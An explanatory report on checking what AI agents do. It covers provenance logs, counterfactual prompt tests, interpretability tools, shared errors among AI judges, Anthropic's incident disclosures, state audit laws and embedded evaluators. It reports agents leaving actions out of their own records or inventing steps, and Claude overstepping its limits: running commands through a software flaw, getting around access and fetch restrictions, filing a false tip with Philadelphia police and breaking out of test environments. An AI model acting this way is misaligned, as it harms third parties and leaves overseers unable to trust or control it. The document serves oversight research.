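Most office tasks have no such exact definition of success, so the manager may have to settle for finding out what the agent did. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe a way to do this for an agent that diagnoses database faults without supervision. The agent keeps its own record of each step, including what it did, why, and what it concluded. Three other programs record its actions separately:

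- One sits between the agent and its tools, and copies every request and reply.
- Another records each command that the agent gives to the operating system, before the command runs.
- The third watches the agent's folders for files that it creates, changes or deletes.

The agent can read these logs but has no permission to change them. After each job, another program compares them with the agent's record, looking for steps the agent may have invented, which appear only in its record, and actions it left out, which appear only in the logs. The program also compares the details. In one example, an agent reported searching in the Montreal region, but its request had gone to Ashburn. The logs show the mismatch whether the agent was confused or lying.

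The comparison produces a fidelity score between 0 and 1, along with separate figures for matched, invented and hidden actions. The separate figures are probably more useful. Suppose the manager's agent records opening 200 invoices, but the logs show that it opened 188 and sent one email to a supplier. Twelve of its 200 recorded steps are unsupported, and only one of the 189 logged actions is missing from its record. That email may still be the more serious problem if it contained a competitor's prices.

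Logs are also incomplete. A log of commands shows that an agent started a script, but not everything the script did. If the script sent data to an outside address and saved no files, these three logs might not show the transfer. A record of network traffic, kept on another machine, would show the connection.

Even a complete log of an agent's actions does not show why it took them. Vispute and Kadam describe two runs with identical logs. In both, the agent checks whether a database is accepting connections, but in one it is working through a list of possible faults, and in the other it has noticed a clue in an error message. They acknowledge that the reasons an agent states are still its own account, and compare them to a doctor's case notes, which are useful although the doctor writes them. They suggest testing whether stated intentions fit the actions that follow, for instance whether an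 agent that says it will rule out a certain fault then looks for it. This would catch statements that the agent does not act on, but a stated reason can fit the actions and still be false.

The design protects the logs from the agent but not from the company that runs it, so a supplier in a dispute with the company would still want a copy held by someone else. Vispute and Kadam say testing on varied workloads is ongoing, so it is too early to know how often agents' own records fail such a comparison.

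### Changing the input and running the model again

Counterfactual tests, such as changing the supplier's name on an invoice and running the agent again, can provide evidence about the agent's reasons. But the manager first has to suspect that the name matters. *Would this change your answer?*, published in August 2026, describes a system called CHIVE that looks for unexpected behaviour and then searches for its cause.

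It works in four steps:

1. Run a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly taken from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have an investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and pick out surprising behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them.
3. Let the investigator edit the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and run the model again after each edit. Another model answers the same yes-or-no question about every response, which makes the results comparable.
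4. Have a judge, also an AI model, score how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

One investigation examined a mistake that Google's Gemma-3-27B made about a short piece of code named randomNum. The code takes two numbers, picks a random whole number from zero up to one less than the first, and adds the second. Given 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 runs.

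The programmer had named the two numbers "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 runs. Other names that suggested a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also produced the mistake, while neutral names prevented it. Gemma apparently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic. Its answer contained no sign of this, and a reader who noticed the error could reasonably have blamed bad arithmetic.

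In another case, a model told to respond with "NO other text" invented the name of a file it needed. Without that rule, it reported that the file was missing. An office could easily give its agent a similar instruction to keep reports short, and a test like this would show whether the instruction leads the agent to invent details instead of reporting problems.

### What the experiments can and cannot establish

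A thorough investigation cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model, and a shorter one about $0.90. At the higher price, the manager could investigate a finding about each of her 200 invoices for $380, plus the cost of running her own agent. Long contracts would probably raise the cost. Cheaper models also succeeded as investigators, at less than a tenth of Opus's cost.

Anyone with access to the model can reproduce the measured results of the experiments. When another agent carried out the same edits from a written description, about 90% of the results held up. The explanations built on these results often sound compelling, but the researchers expect many to be partly wrong or to miss important causes, so they do not treat them as established facts.

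Some behaviour has no cause that an edit can isolate. The main character of a story, for instance, may change from Sarah to Anna after almost any small change to the prompt. An edit can also change several things at once, which makes the result hard to interpret. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and *Would this change your answer?* lists unspoken awareness of being tested among the causes for which no clean experiment exists.

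The same method can test the reason a system gives for its own decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applies it to systems that decide whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. Each system has to name the facts that would reverse its decision. The tester changes those facts, runs the system again and counts how often the decision reverses. If a system rejects a patient because the trial accepts only people with stage IV cancer, it should accept the same patient once the tester changes the record to stage IV.

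The researchers' system, VERDICT, passes this test by design, at least within its own formal rules. A language model translates the trial's requirements and the patient's record into logical conditions, and a conventional program then derives the decision and the facts that would reverse it. The language model may still mistranslate a requirement, which is the same weakness as a misstated theorem, but a doctor can inspect and correct the translation.

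In systems that do not derive their decisions this way, the test can also miss influences that the explanation leaves out.

### Training models to predict their own behaviour

The researchers also used CHIVE's experiments to train two models to answer questions about their own transcripts, such as whether renaming "max" and "min" would have changed their answer. Opus had investigated the smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B had investigated itself.

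Both became much better at predicting the effects of edits they had not seen in training, including edits to prompts from a different source. They also improved on questions with planted hints, which their training had not included. Earlier training of this kind had mostly worked only on close variants of the training questions.

On new investigations, the trained models still scored within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8, an outsider that had seen only the transcript, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This fits the study's failure to find any sign of privileged access. The researchers point out that someone who can run the model can also find the answer by making the edit, so they regard the prediction task mainly as a way to measure what training can achieve.

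An open-ended explanation would be more useful, because it could name a cause that nobody had thought to test. Training models to give such explanations had mixed results. The large model's accuracy in reporting whether a hint had influenced its answer rose from 59% to 68%, but the small model did not improve. On other behaviour, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they included confident, specific claims, often wrong, about what would change the answer. Such an explanation might therefore mislead a manager who already understands her agent fairly well.

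### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability research looks for the causes of a model's behaviour in the numbers it calculates between reading a prompt and writing an answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that safety measures based on behaviour alone are not robust against a deceptive model that only appears to have the right aims. Internal evidence could help against such a model, but the paper also lists false confidence, based on partial or incorrect understanding, among the risks of relying on it.

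CHIVE tested three tools that turn these numbers into something a person can read. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activity at a chosen point in the text. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activity into separate features, each with a label.

In the test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and estimated whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. It did this once with only the transcript, and again when allowed to use one of the tools up to five times. If the tool revealed why the model had behaved as it did, the second set of estimates should have been more accurate.

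They did not improve with any of the tools. Across 1,294 questions about Gemma, the change in the score ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. Results were similar when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Opus. The researchers also had another Claude model search overnight for better instructions and settings for the tools, but it found none.

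The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, and it sometimes led Opus to the right answer. But it misled Opus about as often, because it almost never connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. An equivalent tool might show the manager that her agent was representing both a supplier's name and a decision to pay, which she could have guessed from the invoice.

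### Why the tools had worked before

All three tools had helped in earlier studies, in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden habit and challenged an investigator to find it. This training leaves noticeable traces. For example, a model trained to keep a word secret represents that word internally even when the conversation does not contain it, so an investigator can look for concepts that appear in the model's activity but not in the text.

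The causes that CHIVE finds are usually in the text already, such as the name "max" in the code. Nothing looks out of place, so it is hard to tell which of many ordinary features caused the behaviour. Good results on implanted habits may therefore be a poor guide to how a tool will perform on a model's natural behaviour. The same doubt applies to the introspection adapters described earlier, which Shenoy and colleagues tested mostly on models with implanted habits.

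Internal evidence can still be useful. The researchers did not let the tools alter the model's internal activity, because that would have been close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. Studies that do alter it can show causes. Better tools might also find connections that these missed, and nobody knows how many of the questions any tool could have answered from internal activity alone.

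The study also covers only questions that an experiment can answer, because the researchers needed the correct answers to score the tools. Developers most want to look inside a model when no such experiment exists, for instance to find out whether it recognised a test without saying so. If a tool fails on questions with known answers, there is little reason to trust it on these.

Interpretability tools might still suggest causes to test. The researchers examined four published cases in which a tool had done this. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the tool's finding, and asked for the five most likely causes. The cause the tool found was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts in every case. For the manager, asking for a list of likely causes and testing them in turn would probably be cheaper than looking inside the model.

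### How much a second check adds

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of its runs, reports three-quarters of these violations and hides the rest. In 1,000 runs, it breaks the rule 100 times, reporting 75 violations and hiding 25. The other 900 runs have no violations. The manager therefore receives 925 clean reports, 25 of which are false, so a run with a clean report has a 2.7% chance of containing a violation.

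Now she adds a separate check. What matters is the share of the hidden violations that the check also misses, written here as $m$. If neither the report nor the check finds anything, the remaining chance of a violation is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.25 \times m}{0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.25 \times m}$$

The table shows the result for four cases.

| Check added to the report | Violations still undetected | Runs that look clean | Chance that a clean run has a violation |
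|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 925 | 2.70% |
| Misses 20% of violations, whether or not the agent hid them | 5 | 905 | 0.55% |
| Misses 20% of violations, all of them ones the agent hid | 20 | 920 | 2.17% |
| Misses exactly what the agent hides | 25 | 925 | 2.70% |

The second and third checks each catch 80% of violations, and a supplier of checking software could truthfully advertise either one with that figure. But one reduces the remaining risk by about four-fifths and the other by only one-fifth. The last check catches 75% of violations but adds nothing, because it finds only those that the agent has already admitted.

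These figures assume that the manager applies the check to every run, that the rates stay the same from one batch to the next, and that neither the report nor the check raises false alarms. False alarms would make little difference to the remaining risk. If the independent check wrongly flagged a tenth of the good runs, a run that still looked clean would have about a 0.61% chance of containing a violation, but someone would have to look into 90 false alarms. Changes in the rates matter more, since an agent that started hiding half of its violations would double the number that the independent check missed.

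Whether a check is independent also depends on the violation. A log of opened files provides separate evidence about whether the agent opened an invoice. But if the rule is never to email suppliers, the log misses every violation that the agent hides, so a clean log doesn't make a hidden violation less likely. To check that rule, the manager would need the mail server's records.

### AI models that check other models

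Companies often use one AI model to check another, because people cannot read everything agents produce. The checking model might redo the task and compare answers, but it will then pass a wrong answer whenever both models make the same mistake.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how often that happens. They compared models in pairs on the questions both got wrong, using 71 models on one set of test questions and 349 on another. Two models picking wrong answers at random on four-option questions would agree a third of the time. Many pairs agreed much more often than their developers or names would suggest. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, which made up about 22% of all the questions. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

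Related models also share mistakes. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which can also process images, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed. Using a checker from a different company is therefore a sensible precaution, but it does not guarantee that the checker will make different mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models tended to share more of their mistakes. One possible reason is that good models fail mainly on questions with a tempting wrong answer. Another is that some official answers were wrong, in which case the models agreed because they were right. Either way, the manager can't count on a checker's benefit rising in line with its accuracy, because a more accurate checker makes fewer mistakes but may share a larger proportion of them with her agent.

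Later research has looked at panels of AI judges. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites one paper titled *Nine judges, two effective votes* and another titled *Great models think alike and this undermines AI oversight*. A standard formula for averaging correlated measurements shows how nine votes can shrink to two. If $n$ judges have equally reliable scores, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth

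$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, the answer is almost exactly two. Adding judges would hardly help, because even an unlimited number with that correlation would be worth fewer than 2.3.

Some of the research on checking models relies on AI judges with this weakness. In CHIVE, the judge of each investigation was another run of the model that had carried it out. The judge's opinion does not affect the measured effects of the edits, but it does affect which explanations are kept. For one of VERDICT's two sets of test cases, a panel of five GPT-5 judges decided which patients were eligible. Five copies of a model are likely to misread an ambiguous record in the same way, though a clinician did check some of the panel's decisions.

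The manager can measure the overlap directly by planting, say, 100 known violations and seeing which ones the agent and the checker each report. Suppose the agent hides 25 and the checker misses 20. If about 5 of the checker's misses are among the 25, the two probably fail for different reasons. If all 20 are, she has the third case in the table. Researchers had a similar standard for judging the first auditors of the Gujarat factories, because a second team measured the emissions again. The planted mistakes should resemble ones that occur in real work, but she can't be sure they do, because she has never seen the real mistakes that both models miss.

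When the overlap is large, giving the checker different evidence may help more than switching to another model. Given the warehouse's count, even a second copy of the agent's model can find that only ten of the twelve crates billed on the invoice arrived.

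## Developers' own reports and outside audits

The manager with 200 invoices can rerun her agent and plant errors for it to find, but she can't see how its developer trained it or what went wrong in the company's own tests. She has to rely on the developer's account for that. Anthropic, for example, publishes a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out in advance how the company will assess and limit the most serious risks from its models. It also publishes a system card with each new model, a risk report every three to six months, and separate reports on misbehaviour.

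### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October, Anthropic described four kinds of misbehaviour by Claude in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal use, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that the company also cut off live web access for its internal tests.

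ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a tip form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It posed as a witness who remembered someone matching the description near the street named on the page. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

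The police department's statement makes it possible to reconstruct the delay:

- On 18 July, Claude submitted the tip. It went to spam and never reached homicide investigators.
- On 28 September, Anthropic discovered what had happened.
- On 7 October, Anthropic told the police.
- On 9 October, Anthropic published its report.

The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days before it notified the police, so a deadline for reporting known incidents could have shortened only the last nine. The police had the tip in their own system the whole time, but they learned that it was false and came from an AI model only because Anthropic told them.

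Anthropic left the organisations unnamed in its report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without names, readers cannot ask most of the organisations for their side of the story. Philadelphia's police are an exception because they chose to speak publicly.

### The incident that the first search missed

A company can report only the incidents it finds. In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. According to Fortune (2026), this prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude had reached the open internet and gained access to a real organisation's systems. Two of the three organisations had not noticed, according to the headline of *Anthropic discloses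 that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026), so they could not have reported the break-ins.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also describes a fourth case, a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company's first review, which relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, missed the set that included this case. Staff found the set in August while assembling files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

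Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. Finding the known cases is some evidence that the method works on incidents like them. But Claude was reviewing the work of Claude models, and might consistently overlook certain kinds of incident.

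Because Anthropic had to assemble the evidence for METR, it found the gap in the first review without METR having to read anything.

### Two versions of a risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a public version and a private one, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares how the two versions describe AI's effect on the company's own research. The public version described AI as making the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two.

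METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The public wording was consistent with the company's central estimate, so it was not false. But readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two, or how unsure the company was about it.

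In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Whether they had crossed it matters because faster AI research leaves less time to find and fix problems in each new model.

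### What three states require

California, New York and Illinois now require developers to publish some of this information. Their laws apply mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. All three laws follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The table combines details from two other law firms' summaries, DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues.

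| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Published framework and transparency reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
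| Largest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after discovering it, which would have met California's deadline and missed the other two. But these deadlines cover reports to state officials about critical safety incidents, and the tip almost certainly was not one. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the term covers four situations:

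- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

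The Illinois law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Nothing in Anthropic's accounts suggests that the four break-ins posed such a risk. Nobody reported deaths or injuries, and Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. Anthropic therefore voluntarily reported incidents that the law probably would not have required it to disclose.

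The public would also learn less from a mandatory report. Illinois exempts incident reports from its freedom of information law. From 2029, the state's emergency management agency must produce a yearly report for the governor and legislature, with incidents anonymised and combined. It would not show that a model had sent a false tip to a particular police force, or when the company had discovered it.

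Whistleblowers can provide information that a company has left out of its reports. Illinois bars developers from retaliating against employees who work on critical safety incidents and report a serious danger or a breach of the Act. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for such reports and update the employee monthly on the investigation.

### What an Illinois audit covers

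Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly set these terms:

- **Scope.** The auditor examines whether the developer complied with section 10 of the Act, and assesses its internal controls in detail.
- **Independence.** Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but not on condition of a particular result.
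- **Competence.** The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, the large models that the Act covers.
- **Access.** The auditor sees all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying.
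- **Publication.** Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to state officials.
- **Penalties.** A developer that skips the audit, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty. Only the attorney general can sue for it.

The bill's text confines the audit to section 10, although Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the Act's obligations generally. Section 10 covers the safety framework, the transparency report for each model, and the truth of the developer's statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report incidents is in section 15, so the audit does not cover it. The auditor must look at how the framework deals with identifying and responding to incidents, and may find an unreported one that way. But nobody has to check whether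 the developer reported every incident it should have, and Anthropic's first search of its transcripts showed how easily a company can miss one.

The auditor could make the kind of comparison that METR made between the two versions of Anthropic's risk report. The Act forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Describing an estimate of just under two as "not yet" two would probably fall within that exception. An audit could still reveal such a choice if the auditor mentioned it and the developer did not redact it.

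The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. The attorney general could presumably demand that copy in a lawsuit, but the developer might have redacted the passage that would justify suing.

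The penalties are small for companies of this size. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer becomes subject to the audit. Developers may well worry more about a published report of their failings than about the fine.

The Illinois bill would let a developer follow a federal law in place of most of these rules, but only if that law also required independent audits that covered incident reporting, which the Illinois audit does not cover. Two members of Congress from different parties have released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, as DLA Piper describes it, the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system. The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, according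 to Levi and colleagues.

### Self-assessment in the European Union

The EU AI Act takes a different approach, based mainly on what a system is for. Providers of systems that it classes as high-risk must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The law firm Cooley cites this as part of a wider move towards verifying what companies claim. In many cases, however, the provider carries out the check on its own system:

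- For systems used in hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, migration or the courts, the provider assesses itself.
- For biometric systems such as facial recognition, the provider may assess itself if it has fully applied the EU's official technical standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out such assessments.
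- For AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, the provider follows the existing procedure for that product. Depending on the product and its risks, this may involve a notified body.

A company that sells software for rejecting job applicants can therefore declare that it complies without any outside examination. An agent that only checks suppliers' invoices is in none of these groups.

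The Act originally scheduled most requirements for high-risk AI to start in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products to start in August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess the risks they pose to society and to have an independent auditor examine their compliance each year.

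### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, the heads of leading technology companies met President Donald Trump and signed an agreement to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding", ABC News reported. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls the agreement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Courts and regulators cannot enforce a moral obligation, so the accord's value depends on what each company does under it.

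Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more. Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to do the same.

Such access would let evaluators examine much more than a finished model. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo, which tests models for signs that they are covertly working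 against their developers, argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in.

By the end of November, both companies had announced arrangements with evaluators. The terms differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Company laptops, office space, and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers | A handful of models, including at least one that is only for internal use, with their raw reasoning; selected tests and transcripts |
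| What the company can keep out of the published report | Narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and every result about internal-only models |

Anthropic gave six METR staff this access and encourages its employees to speak to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Both have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

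OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing and equipment costs. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and it will give its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication, under the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

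In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. Transluce expects broader access in a second assessment in early 2027 but has not settled the details with OpenAI.

One term in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI resembles a written representation in a financial audit. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from rumors, but a refusal to attest hurts the company less than it would in a financial audit. If OpenAI declines, the main consequence is that the information stays out of the report. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined and explain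 how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

METR will also work at OpenAI, where it plans to look for misbehaviour during the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. Earlier outside testing found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents, and the company has since begun monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of its most capable models.

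### Conclusions without the evidence

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was METR's first big assessment of Anthropic under high access. The evaluators could freely state their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted from the public version most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers advance faster.

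The terms for this assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the categories it described in October. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusions from it. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

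Financial auditors don't publish their clients' bank statements either, so an investor who reads a clean audit opinion takes the underlying evidence on trust. But the auditor followed published standards, and for companies listed in the United States, a regulator inspects samples of auditors' work and can punish failures. No comparable body has inspected METR's evidence, so trust in METR's conclusions depends mostly on its reputation and its candour about what it could not say.

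Anthropic argues for keeping some of the information secret because it could be useful to malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and says that evaluators with deep access can share reasoned conclusions instead. A full description of how a company speeds up its research could indeed help its competitors do the same. One way to reconcile secrecy with outside scrutiny would be to let a second evaluator or a government inspector see the full evidence and check that it supports the published conclusion. The Illinois law does not provide for this, since even state officials receive the redacted report.

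Companies also have self-interested reasons to limit what auditors write. Cooley warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and serve as evidence in lawsuits. It advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. Clients worried about these risks may press auditors to put less in writing.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

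In September, before Anthropic and METR had announced their terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be a meaningful check because it was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff, and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants.

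METR's published findings partly answer the concern about its ties to Anthropic. METR criticised the wording of Anthropic's risk report, suggested that the company might already have crossed its own warning threshold, and told readers that most of its best evidence was missing. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would not have done this. The findings show that METR was willing to disagree in public on some points, but it might still have been harsher without those ties.

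METR has only six embedded staff, and Anthropic's search for break-ins covered 481 million transcripts, or about 80 million for each of them. They will have to rely on samples and on AI models to do most of the reading. If those are Claude models, the evaluators may miss the same things Anthropic did.

Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer, because the deepest access so far is voluntary. Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot send its examiners away, and METR has its access because Anthropic chose to give it. A developer can't legally refuse the Illinois audit, but that audit gives shallower access. The auditor may have to work under restrictions on taking notes, and state officials are not promised the full report.

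Illinois also lets the developer choose its auditor and hire a different firm each year. The Act bans paying for a particular result, but auditors may still want to please the developer so that they are hired again. It contains none of the measures that made auditors more accurate in the Gujarat experiment, such as random assignment and repeat inspections. Federal licensing would let the government remove a bad auditor, but under the discussion draft, developers would still hire their own.

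### Finding auditors and standards for them

The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have detailed standards for auditing company accounts, but there are none yet for deciding whether a company's tests for catastrophic risk were good enough. Cooley observes that an AI audit goes beyond traditional compliance exercises because it requires judgements about a model's safety and how well safeguards work. One auditor might accept a written record that the developer tested a safeguard, while another might insist on trying to break it, and both could reasonably say that they had followed the Act.

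Some common rules are emerging. Transluce will document its working conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. The standard should make it easier to compare evaluators' access and independence, but it does not specify what result a developer has to achieve. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests would let a second auditor check the first auditor's results.

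Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising each assessment around specific safety claims, which the evaluators then try to verify or falsify. Apollo will examine four such claims at OpenAI:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls.
2. Thorough tests do not provoke them into doing so.
3. They have not tried to do so during internal use.
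4. Any reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

The approach makes a vague assurance much easier to check. A single transcript in which a model tried to disable its monitoring would disprove the third claim. Proving it would be much harder, because the evaluators would have to know that the records were complete and that they had missed nothing in them. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings.

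Qualified auditors are also scarce, and METR is already working at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Many of the people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a developer or might want to, so it is hard to find auditors who are both expert and independent. Mowshowitz thinks the interpretability company Goodfire, OpenAI's fourth assessor, looks much like a contractor, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

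The supply of auditors may improve before the first Illinois audits in 2028. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit to find problems early. Trial audits would also give new audit firms experience, although a firm that learned the work entirely from one developer might come to depend on that developer.

### Following a framework and being safe

A safety framework is a set of rules that a company writes for itself. Illinois specifies the subjects the framework must cover, such as how the company sets its risk thresholds and protects its model weights, but lets the company choose the thresholds and safeguards. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company followed its framework without establishing that its model is safe.

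Suppose a framework requires the company to test every new model for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to add safeguards if the model scores above 60%. The model scores 55%, so the company releases it without the added safeguards. The auditor can check that the test took place, that the score was really 55% and that the right person approved the release. Even if all of this is true, the test may have been too easy to reveal what the model can do, or a model that scores 55% may already be dangerous. The company also has a reason to set the threshold high, because that makes the framework easier to comply with.

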